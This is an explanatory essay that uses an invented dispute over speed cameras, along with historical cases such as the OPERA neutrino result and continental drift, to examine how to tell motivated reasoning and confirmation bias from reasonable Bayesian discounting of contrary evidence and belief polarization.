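# Telling Motivated Reasoning from Reasonable Updating When Someone Discounts Contrary Evidence

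## What is someone accused of when they are said to ignore the evidence?

People who disagree about a matter of fact often accuse each other of ignoring the evidence. Psychologists have studied the behaviour behind this accusation for decades, usually under the names confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, in experiments on subjects such as capital punishment, gun control, climate change and video games (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*). Philosophers ask what makes a belief reasonable. Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory, specifies how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief.

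In an invented dispute, a study finds that speed cameras did not reduce crashes on the roads where a county installed them. Before reading it, Ana was 90% sure that cameras reduce crashes, and she still thinks they do. Ben had put the chance at 30%, and he thinks the study settles the question. Ana once campaigned for cameras in her own town, and Ben has paid two speeding fines. Ben says that Ana is ignoring the evidence because she cannot bear to have been wrong. Ana replies that Ben would have looked for flaws in the study if it had found that cameras reduce crashes.

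The accusation goes back at least to Francis Bacon, who wrote in the *First Book of Aphorisms* of his *Novum Organum* (1620) that the mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it, and neglects contrary instances or "by some distinction sets aside and rejects" them. He told of a man looking at a temple picture of people who had made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. Asked whether he now acknowledged the gods' power, the man asked where the painter had put those who drowned after their vows. Bacon allowed that people may hold an opinion because it is the received one or because it is agreeable to them, but he thought affirmative cases excite the intellect more than negative ones even when the opinion gives no pleasure.

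### Two claims in one accusation

Ben claims both that Ana's belief is out of line with the evidence and that she holds it because of a wish. Like most people, he treats these as one claim, but either can be true while the other is false.

Philosophers commonly distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of those reasons, as Silva and Oliveira do in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, the philosopher John Turri imagines two jurors who have followed a trial closely and have good evidence that the defendant is guilty, which he is. One believes it because of the evidence, and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Although both are right, only the first juror knows that the defendant is guilty.

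The same can be true of Ana, with a wish in place of the suspicion. Suppose she has read a dozen sound studies that found fewer crashes after cameras went up, enough to make 90% a sensible figure, but she stays at 90% because of the memory of her campaign. Then Ben is right about why she holds her view, but wrong about what the evidence supports. Turri adds a juror who reasons from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but who thinks these make guilt likely only because of a tea-leaf reading. So someone can sincerely cite the right evidence and still handle it badly.

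Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief rest on one reason and not another. Some hold that the reason must have caused the belief, while others hold that the believer need only think that the reason supports it. On the latter view, Ana's belief rests on the dozen studies as soon as she sincerely takes them to support it, even if her campaign is also influencing her. Ben's complaint is about causes, so the causal view fits it better. Silva and Oliveira also report a suggestion by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that the conditions under which a person would go on believing something reveal her actual reasons for it. If journals retracted all dozen studies tomorrow and Ana stayed at 90%, the studies were not what kept her confidence at that level.

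The opposite case, in which a belief is out of line with the evidence but no wish is behind it, is just as easy to find. Ben might misread a table or have learned a bad rule of thumb for judging studies. *Confirmation Bias*, a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998), reports that people handle evidence one-sidedly even when they test claims in which they have no stake. Wanting the truth does not always help either. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought harder than the rest and, as a result, let irrelevant information sway their predictions more.

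Proving one claim therefore does not prove the other. Ana's campaign shows that she had something to lose, but not whether 90% is too high. Even if 90% is too high, the campaign may not be the reason. Ben has to start with the evidence in any case, because nobody can recognise a biased judgement without some idea of what an unbiased one would look like, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out.

### A standard for how far evidence should move a belief

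The usual standard comes from probability theory. A person's **prior** is how probable she thinks a claim is before she sees a piece of evidence, and her **posterior** is how probable she thinks it is afterwards. The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change her belief.

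The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ana's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and Ben's 30% is odds of 3 to 7. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives, the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Revising a belief in this way is **Bayesian updating**. Suppose a bag holds either 60% red chips and 40% blue, or the reverse, and a coin toss decided which. Someone draws a red chip. That draw has a probability of 0.6 if the bag is the mostly red one and 0.4 if it is the other, so the odds that it is the mostly red one become:

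1/1 × 0.6/0.4 = 3/2, which is a probability of 60%.

With chips, everybody can work out the likelihood ratio. The speed-camera study is harder, because its ratio depends on how often such a study would find no reduction if cameras did work, and that depends on its size, the roads the county chose and much else. Ben can correctly say that an unchanged number of crashes is what one would expect if cameras were useless. But he also has to ask how probable the same result would be if cameras worked and the study was too small to show it, and he is likely to skip that question. Nickerson reports that people often consider only the first of these probabilities, and that some researchers attribute much of what others had called confirmation bias to this habit.

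The ratio also depends on **auxiliary assumptions**, background claims that connect the result to the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of medical tests, which a doctor can interpret only with assumptions about how each disease affects blood counts or sugar levels. In the county, the assumptions include that the cameras were switched on and that the police recorded crashes in the same way before and after. Ana may doubt one of them and so give the study less weight than it would have at face value. This is called **discounting** the study. Whether she is entitled to do so, and how far the study should then move her or Ben, depends on how good her grounds for doubt are.

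The phrase "the evidence" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the new study or everything Ana has learned. On the Bayesian view, a reasonable person proportions her confidence to her total evidence, and Ana's prior reflects what she learned before this study. If her dozen earlier studies were good, she can take the new one fully into account, lower her confidence by the right amount, and still think that cameras probably work. Ben sees that Ana read a study against her view and kept the view, but that alone does not establish that she ignored anything.

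### Four failings behind one phrase

Even if Ana has treated the study wrongly, "ignoring the evidence" could mean several different faults, each requiring different proof.

She may have **sought evidence selectively**. If all her reading comes from a road-safety group's newsletter that reprints only favourable studies, she can weigh each study correctly and still end up too confident, because she saw a skewed selection and didn't allow for how the newsletter chose it. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that searching for evidence and evaluating it need separate standards, and that the standards for search are hard to specify. Nobody can read everything, and one unlucky choice of reading is not in itself a bias.

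Another possibility is a **double standard**. Ana dismisses the new study because it covered only two years, but she praised an earlier two-year study that found fewer crashes. The problem is that she treats *congenial* evidence, which supports what a person believes or wants to believe, differently from *uncongenial* evidence, which goes against it. Nickerson notes that people who do this don't necessarily overlook the unwelcome evidence. More often they try to discredit it or explain it away, as Bacon's reasoners did with their distinctions. Ana's objection to the new study may be sound by itself, so Ben has to show how she treated both kinds of evidence.

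Or Ana may **update too little**. In experiments from the 1960s, psychologists had people watch chips being drawn from bags like the one above and say how sure they were about which bag it was. Three red chips in a row, each returned to the bag after the draw, should raise a person's confidence from 50% to about 77%. Participants moved in the right direction but generally not far enough, and Hahn and Harris report that the gap tended to grow as evidence accumulated. Researchers called this conservatism. Participants had no reason to prefer one bag over the other, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation. One likely contributor was that people misjudged how much evidence each draw provided. A person who updates too little in this way underweights welcome and unwelcome studies alike.

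Finally, she may be **saying what she does not believe**. Attorneys present the evidence for one side because that is their job, and debaters mention counterarguments to rebut them. If Ana speaks for the road-safety group, she might tell a public meeting that the study changes nothing, even though her own confidence has dropped from 90% to 75%. Her beliefs may then be reasonable, and Ben's complaint is really about her candour. Nickerson distinguishes this deliberate case-building from the unwitting kind that interests psychologists, though he concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

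### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. The definition doesn't require wanting the belief to be true. The term became attached to an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which people tried to discover a rule about number triplets. The experiment drew attention because many of them proposed only triplets that fitted their own guess. According to Hahn and Harris, participants did not need to want their guess to be right, and most eventually found the rule. Later writers used the term more broadly for biased memory, biased weighing of evidence and stubbornness in general, until it overlapped heavily with motivated reasoning. Nickerson's account includes both motivated and unmotivated forms. When Ben accuses Ana of confirmation bias,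 he is therefore saying less than he may think, since she could be guilty of it without caring whether cameras work.

**Motivated reasoning** involves a wish, and Kunda distinguished two kinds of motive. An **accuracy motive** is the wish to reach a true conclusion, whatever it turns out to be. Experimenters create it by giving people more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any particular answer more attractive, such as by telling them they will have to defend their judgement. A **directional motive** is the wish to reach one particular conclusion. Researchers now mostly use the term motivated reasoning for cases in which a directional motive affects what a person concludes.

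The two motives can operate in one person at the same time. Hutmacher and colleagues defend this view against the alternative that more of one means less of the other. Their view seems to fit Ana better, since she may badly want to know what prevents crashes and also want to have been right. It is less clear which wishes count. Kunda included any preference about the outcome, which would cover Ben's fines. Others have suggested that such stakes matter only to the extent that they affect a person's sense of who they are, in which case Ana's campaign is more likely than Ben's fines to bias reasoning.

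According to Kunda, people with a directional motive still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach that conclusion "only to the extent that reason permits". The motive affects which memories come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers more of her past successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She does not notice this selection, so she feels objective, though with other wishes she might have justified the opposite conclusion just as sincerely. When she cannot build a persuasive case, she often has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

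This makes Ben's job harder. If Kunda is right, a motivated Ana will sincerely offer reasons, some of them good. An unmotivated Ana would have reasons too. In the 1970s critics made a related objection to every study that claimed to show people believing what suited them. The participants might have found those conclusions more plausible simply because of what they already believed. Similarly, Ana's 90% confidence could explain everything that Ben attributes to her campaign.

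## When is it reasonable to discount evidence against a belief?

Ana's high prior excuses her only if her final confidence is about what a reasonable person's would be. Checking this requires a likelihood ratio for the study. Suppose that before anyone knew the result, Ana and Ben agreed that the study was 70% likely to be reliable. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats a reliable study as always right and an unreliable one as no better than a coin toss, though real studies don't divide so neatly.

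If cameras work, only an unreliable study can find no reduction in crashes, and it does so half the time, which gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If cameras do not work, a reliable study always finds no reduction and an unreliable one finds none half the time, which gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, for both of them:

Ana: 9/1 × 0.15/0.85 = 1.59, which is a probability of 61%.

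Ben: 3/7 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.08, which is a probability of 7%.

So Ana should become much less confident but may keep her view. If she says afterwards that she is 88% sure, Ben can fairly complain that she has lowered her confidence too little.

The result should also change how much each of them trusts the study. Ana was 90% sure that a reliable study would find fewer crashes, so the opposite finding is a sign to her that something went wrong. She puts the chance that the study is reliable and finds no reduction at 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that it is unreliable and finds no reduction at 0.15, so her trust in it falls from 70% to 0.07/0.22, or 32%. The same calculation for Ben gives 0.49/0.64, so his trust rises to 77%. Ben will correctly notice that Ana thought well of the study until she saw its result, but Bayes' rule requires her to change her mind in this way. Hahn and Harris report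 some evidence that people naturally judge how reliable a source is by how expected its message was.

Ana would be making a mistake if she now replaced her original 70% trust in the study with her new 32% and weighed the study again, though this feels like the same reasoning. The 61% already includes her doubts about the study. Doing this would bring her to 82%, because she would have used her prior twice, once to lower her trust and again to reach her conclusion.

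### Dismissing one study and dismissing three

Suppose that two more studies appear, each as likely to be reliable as the first, and neither finds a reduction.

| Unfavourable studies | Ana's confidence that cameras work | Her trust in the first study | Chance of these results if cameras work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | |
| 1 | 61% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | 22% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 78% | 0.3% |

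Ana can easily discount one study, since she only has to suppose that it was unreliable and happened to come out the wrong way. To keep believing in cameras after three, she has to suppose that all of them were unreliable and erred in the same direction, which would happen about once in 300 times. She should also give up her low opinion of the first study, because the later ones agree with it. If she finds a new objection to each study as it comes out and is still about 90% confident after the third, her confidence is indefensible, even if every objection sounds sensible.

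These figures assume the studies are independent, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the others. If all three teams relied on the same police records, and the records wrongly showed no change, the second and third studies would only repeat the first one's error, and Ana could stay at 61%. Whether studies share a flaw is often uncertain, and Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025) argue in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* that disagreement on this point alone can drive people's beliefs apart. But Ana would have to say what the shared flaw is, and then Ben could look for it.

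### How scientists rated research on telepathy

Scientists rate studies partly by whether the results agree with what they already believe, as Jonathan Koehler found in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In one of his two experiments, described in MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), he gave science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. The students rated a study more favourably when it agreed with the belief he had given them, and the difference was larger among those with strong beliefs.

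In the other experiment, Koehler studied people who already disagreed, parapsychologists (who study phenomena such as telepathy) and sceptics. According to the blogger ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% and 30% of them replied. Each judged an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to pick up an image that someone elsewhere is concentrating on. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the methods, such as how the experimenters chose images at random and kept sender and receiver apart. Both groups gave higher marks to the report whose result they agreed with. This tendency was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the samples of roughly 75 parapsychologists and 40 sceptics are too small to make much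 of it.

The speed-camera example also produces this pattern, even though the pattern looks like prejudice. Had the county's study used the same methods but found fewer crashes, Ana's trust in it would have risen to 81% instead of falling to 32%. Ben, whose prior is closer to even, would give 58% or 77%, depending on the result. The stronger belief produces the larger gap, as it did among Koehler's students. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, conclude that ratings of this kind do not show that people break Bayes' rule. They add that the ratings do not show that people follow it either, because a Bayesian model can fit almost any behaviour if the modeller is free to choose the priors and the likelihoods.

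In Koehler's results, the effect was larger for broad judgements, such as how good the study was overall, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This is roughly what we should hope for, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect that something went wrong somewhere, but it does not change the procedure the study describes. A reader who marks down a clearly described and adequate procedure because of the result is less justified than one who doubts the study as a whole.

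### Knowing that contrary evidence must be misleading

Ana's confidence can lower her trust in one study. The dogmatism paradox is an argument that would let her throw out every contrary study unread. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge, and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, published the first discussion of it in 1973. Suppose Ana knows that cameras work. Any evidence that they don't is then misleading, because it is evidence against something true. It makes sense to disregard evidence that one knows to be misleading, so Ana may disregard all future evidence against cameras. Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion is a bad policy for learning about anything.

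Harman replied that the argument overlooks "the way actually having evidence can make a difference" (quoted in *dogmatism and dogmatism*, 2022). On Monday Ana may know that cameras work, and may rightly infer that any contrary evidence would be misleading. After she reads the county's study on Tuesday, she may no longer know that cameras work, in which case she can't conclude that the study is misleading. Similarly, in the camera arithmetic, Ana's 90% applies only before she reads the study, and afterwards she has to reason from 61%.

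In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) also takes it as a principle that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. A dogmatist violates this principle. Suppose she has no opinion and consults two equally reliable experts who contradict each other. She believes whichever one she sees first and dismisses the other, even if she chose the first only because his office was nearer. If she had seen them in the other order, she would have ended up with the opposite belief on the same evidence.

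He also uses the principle against a milder policy, under which a person reads the contrary evidence but gives it less weight because her existing belief is well supported. This is the double use of a prior described above. For example, someone might start at 50% and read one study in favour of cameras and one against, each 70% likely to be reliable. By Bayes' rule, she moves to 85% and then back to 50%, or to 15% and then back to 50% if she reads the studies in the other order. If she lets the first study lower her trust in the second, and then weighs the second at that lower trust, she ends at 70% when the favourable study comes first and at 30% when it comes second.

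People can sometimes reasonably dismiss an argument they haven't read or can't refute. Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries were justified in rejecting his arguments that motion is impossible, even if none of them could find the flaw. Kripke admitted that he had not read much in defence of astrology and had sometimes ignored specific evidence for it that he could not refute. People can also have separate reasons for distrust. If a bank tells its customers it will never phone to ask for a password, they have good reason to disbelieve any caller who asks for one, however convincing he sounds. Ana would have such a reason if the county's own engineers had told her, before the study came out, that half the cameras had been switched off. Her distrust would then rest on a claim Ben could check, whatever she thinks of cameras.

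### Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence

People who want to explain away unwelcome evidence often scrutinize it unusually closely, a tendency that Edwards and Smith (1996) tested with arguments on subjects such as the death penalty. Kelly defends this extra scrutiny up to a point, and his defence depends on the role the prior belief plays.

He imagines Socrates offering Cebes an argument that human beings have immortal souls, which Cebes does not believe. In one version, Cebes reasons that since the conclusion is false, the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and he looks no further. In the other, the same suspicion makes him study the argument so closely that he finds an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. He rejects the argument in both versions, though he would have accepted it if he had started without an opinion. But in the second version, his disbelief only explains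 why he looked closely. His reason for rejecting the argument is the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls.

Kelly extends the point to wishes. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, openly looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to be able to conclude that people have it. Kelly thinks Nozick was at fault if the wish made him overrate his objections, but not if it led him to a real flaw. Similarly, if Ana spends an evening on the county's report and discovers that the county raised the speed limit on those roads in the month it installed the cameras, she has found a serious problem, even if Ben is right that she would never have looked so hard at a favourable study.

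Kelly also notes that scientists put far more effort into examining results that clash with an accepted theory than results the theory already explains. Few people think this unreasonable. The extra effort often turns up a rival explanation, and how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which other explanations one knows of. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence tends to look no further. A disbeliever looks for some other difference between the two states that could explain the gap, and if she finds a plausible one, she is right to give the evidence less weight than he does.

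Checking only the unfavourable studies skews the evidence when there are many of them. Suppose that Ana has twenty studies, ten on each side, and that half of all studies contain a serious flaw that an evening's work would expose. If she examines only the unfavourable ones, she correctly strikes out five, and is left with ten studies for cameras and five against. The balance is wrong, even though she has made no mistake about any single study. Kelly accepts this. He holds that someone unaware of searching in this lopsided way can reasonably believe what her remaining evidence supports, but that anyone who has learned of the tendency should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, doubts that even people who recognise their situation must always lower their confidence, while McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism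 and belief polarization*, denies that beliefs formed in this way are justified at all. In Ana's case Kelly's advice seems right and easy to follow, because she knows that she has not checked the ten favourable studies and has no reason to expect them to be better made than the others.

### Which assumption takes the blame

Ana's discovery about the speed limit illustrates a general problem that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described at the start of the twentieth century. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes him. Somebody who wants to keep a favourite theory can therefore always blame an auxiliary assumption.

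It is sometimes reasonable to discount evidence against a belief. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Gershman (2019) uses the case to show that protecting a theory in this way can lead to a discovery. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, but astronomers found only the first planet. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later made this kind of difference central to his account of good and bad research programmes.

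Bayes' rule can help determine how much to doubt each assumption behind a failed prediction before anyone has investigated which one is wrong. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to observations that the moon appeared to be slowly speeding up. Astronomers celebrated when Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and concluded that something else, such as tidal friction, must be affecting the earth's rotation.

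Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure of the auxiliary assumption that influences like tidal friction were too small to matter. He also estimates that only about 2% of the confidence such an astronomer gave to rival theories went to rivals that would have produced the moon's speeding up by themselves. With these figures, the conflict lowers confidence in Newton's theory only to 89.7%, while confidence in the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.3%. Newton's theory loses so little because nearly all its rivals also failed to predict the speeding up, so switching to one of them would not have explained it. If every rival had predicted it, confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen to 78%.

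Dorling thinks this protection is common in physics and rare in the social sciences, where it is usually easy to find a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, when nearly every competing theory expected them to rise. Ana is in a similar position, because the obvious rival to her view is that cameras do nothing, which predicts an unchanged number of crashes. She can put some of the blame on the study, but the result also counts against her belief, so it falls to 61% rather than 89%.

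Not everyone accepts that this solves Duhem's problem. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers an alternative that isolates the effect of learning that the theory and the assumption cannot both be true. Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian confirmation and auxiliary hypotheses revisited*, reply that his version depends on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, makes the more basic objection that reconstructing scientists' degrees of belief does not show which hypothesis deserves the blame, although scientists regularly find out. Her criticism is the most useful one for Ana and Ben, because Ana can use the arithmetic to work out how suspicious to be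 of the study, but somebody still has to check the speed limits.

### Neutrinos and continents

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, seemed to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos travelled 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The team had three years of data, and chance alone would almost never have produced such a result. They asked other physicists to help find a mistake, and most physicists assumed there was one.

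Physicists had good grounds to doubt OPERA's measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light. A century of experiments had supported the theory that nothing can. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached the earth within hours of its light after travelling for more than 160,000 years. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. That comparison was not conclusive, since those neutrinos carried much less energy. But the team's statistics covered only random error. If one in a hundred timing experiments this complicated contains an unnoticed fault big enough to mimic the effect, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than 100, however many neutrinos the team records. A physicist who had put the chance of faster-than-light neutrinos at one in a million should then have raised it to about one in ten thousand.

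In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same answer. This removed one possible source of error, but the repeat used the same timing equipment, so it was not an independent study of the kind Ana's calculation requires. Early in 2012 the team found that a badly connected optical fibre cable had distorted the timing, and ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

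Geologists had rejected a surprising claim with similar confidence and were wrong. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, fossils of the same land and freshwater species on both sides of the Atlantic, and marks of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists, especially in the United States, did not accept drift until the 1960s, when studies of magnetism in the ocean floor showed that the floor was spreading.

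Some of the geologists' objections to Wegener's theory of continental drift were sound. Wegener suggested that forces from the earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, which was hundreds of times too fast. But doubts about the cause of drift are weak grounds for denying that it happened, and geologists had accepted the ice ages long before anyone agreed on what caused them. To explain the fossils without drift, many geologists supposed that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. They added this assumption to save their position, and it fitted badly with their own view that continental rock floats on denser rock below. The coasts, the fossils and the glacial marks were also largely separate lines of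 evidence, so explaining one did little to remove the others. In 1925 it was reasonable for a geologist to think drift unproven and probably wrong, but it is harder to defend those who considered the matter closed.

Whether people discount evidence reasonably depends on whether their initial confidence was justified, whether they looked for the fault they suspected, and whether they adjusted their confidence as independent evidence built up. It doesn't depend on whether they turn out to be right. A physicist who laughed at the OPERA result without knowing anything about neutrinos was right, but no more reasonable than if the cable had been sound. After one unfavourable study, Ana should be 61% sure that cameras work, so she can be perfectly reasonable and still have a 39% chance of being wrong.

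### Should the conclusion count when someone judges the evidence?

Hahn and Harris argue that people with different beliefs need not give the same report the same weight. Most of what people know comes from reports, they say, and a report that conflicts with what someone already has reason to believe is a reason to trust its source less. Many people would disagree, because they think a study is only as good as its methods and that anyone who rates it by its result is biased by definition. Psychologists have often relied on this standard. Under one version, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls the neutral evidence principle, evidence that fits a belief and its opposite equally well should not strengthen the belief.

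In the simplest case, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose Ana reads one study for cameras and one against, each with the same 70% chance of being reliable. Bayes' rule brings her back to exactly 90%, as Baron's principle requires. Yet she should now think the favourable study 74% likely to be reliable and the unfavourable one 8%. Her ratings are as lopsided as those of Koehler's scientists, even though her belief has not changed. If she ended up at 95%, she would have broken both standards. The two sides do disagree when the same source reports again. Suppose the county's team, whose reliability carries over from one project to the next, now finds that speed bumps do not reduce crashes either. Ana thinks the team is 32% likely to be reliable and Ben thinks it is 77% likely, so the likelihood ratio of this report is about 0.5 for her and 0.13 for him, and neither has made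 a mistake.

There is still a good argument for the stricter standard when one person judges evidence on behalf of others. A journal reviewer who marks down a paper because he finds its result implausible presents his own prior as a fact about the paper. The editor, who has a prior too, may then count the same doubt twice. Tappin and Gadsby defend the Bayesian reading of such ratings but accept that it does not make them desirable by every standard. So Ana can reasonably let the result affect her own trust in the study, but if a committee asks her how well the county carried it out, she should describe what the county did.

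MacCoun points out another reason to treat the two sides unequally when making a decision. Suppose Ana thinks scrapping cameras that work would be four times as bad as keeping cameras that don't. She should then vote to scrap them only when she is at least 80% sure they are useless, so she can demand much stronger evidence against cameras than for them. This justifies a different vote, but MacCoun is clear that it does not justify a different estimate of how strongly the study counts.

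The most serious objection to the Bayesian standard is that it lets people start with any prior they like. Someone who begins 99.99% certain that cameras work will still be 98% certain after three unfavourable studies, and will have followed the rule perfectly. The rule covers only how to revise a belief, not whether the belief was justified to begin with. The best-known work on this subject is an experiment on the death penalty by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They thought that people may reasonably find studies that agree with their views more convincing, and are open to criticism only if they held those views more strongly than their earlier evidence warranted. Kelly's argument about order shows that even a justified belief must not be used twice, but it does not refute their condition.

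This condition is hard to apply in general, because every prior was once the posterior of an earlier one, and, as MacCoun notes, philosophers and statisticians still dispute whether a personal prior has any authority. It is easier to apply to a particular case. If Ana's 90% came from a dozen sound studies by different teams, she can reasonably start from that figure when she reads the county's report. If it came from her old campaign leaflets, 61% is still too high, even if her arithmetic is correct.

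## Can reasonable people see the same evidence and move further apart?

The county's study made both Ana and Ben less confident that cameras work, because they agreed on its likelihood ratio. **Belief polarization** occurs when two people's beliefs move further apart after both see the same evidence. In the most puzzling cases, one person becomes more confident of a claim and the other less. Two psychologists wrote in 1982 that this pattern is "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) quote them in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* and reply that such polarization can follow from Bayes' rule.

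### A second belief that decides what the evidence means

In one simple example, Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is. They read the board the same way but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about who is playing which colour.

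In a dispute over cameras, the second question might be whether the people who evaluated them are honest. Suppose a city publishes a favourable report on its cameras. Two residents, Carla and Dan, were both 50% sure that the cameras work, and they agree on how likely such a report was in each case:

| | Cameras work | Cameras don't work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluators | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evaluators covering up | 0.5 | 0.9 |

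Carla puts the chance of a cover-up at 10%, and Dan puts it at 90%. Each has to average over the two kinds of evaluator:

Carla gives the evidence a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if cameras work, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if they don't. Her confidence rises to 0.77/1.04, or 74%.

For Dan, the probability of seeing this evidence is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 if cameras work, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 if they don't. His confidence that they work falls to 0.53/(0.53 + 0.83), or 39%.

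With these figures, anyone who puts the chance of a cover-up below 60% should become more confident in the cameras, and anyone who puts it above 60% should become less confident.

Dan's confidence falls below 50% because he thinks a city has more reason to advertise useless cameras than working ones. If he only distrusted the evaluators, and thought they published favourable reports whatever the facts were, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and his confidence would not change. His view of the city's motives also implies that his confidence should have risen to 73% if no favourable report had appeared. If it would have fallen then too, no set of starting beliefs can justify his reasoning. He would be like a gambler Jern and colleagues describe, who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin produces red, black or green.

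Jern and colleagues also work out when people can move in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and people agree on how it depends, they must all move the same way. If something else also affects the evidence, such as the evaluators' honesty, people who disagree about it may move in opposite directions. To see whether this requires carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each arrangement of beliefs they tested. Two people moved apart in between 5% and 12% of the trials. Real disputes don't draw their probabilities at random, but the result does show that cases like Carla and Dan's don't require carefully chosen numbers.

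### Why whole camps move apart

Experiments on polarization usually compare groups, and divergence between groups is harder to explain than divergence between two people. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, point out that if people's views on cameras were unrelated to their views on the city's honesty, the report would push about as many supporters and opponents apart as it brought closer together, so the camps as a whole would stay the same distance apart. Many psychologists conclude that when camps do move apart, people must be choosing a second belief, such as whether the city is honest, to protect the first.

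Benoît and Dubra offer another explanation. They show that unbiased groups move apart when new evidence is open to two readings and resembles the evidence on which people formed their opinions. Suppose the same evaluators publish a second favourable report, and Carla goes from 74% to 84% while Dan goes from 39% to 28%. An experimenter who had met them only after the first report would have seen a supporter and an opponent read the same document and both become surer of their views. But the first report had already made Carla a supporter because she trusts the city, and Dan an opponent because he doesn't.

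They apply this to an experiment published in 1991 by the psychologist Scott Plous, who gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that had put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes. Supporters then thought deterrence safer than before, and opponents thought it less safe. The safeguards caught the failure, so the alarm was good news to people who care most about safeguards and bad news to people who care most about avoiding failures. Most participants already knew of the incident. Those who had heard of such near misses and still favoured deterrence were probably the ones who cared most about safeguards, so more details of the same kind would reassure them.

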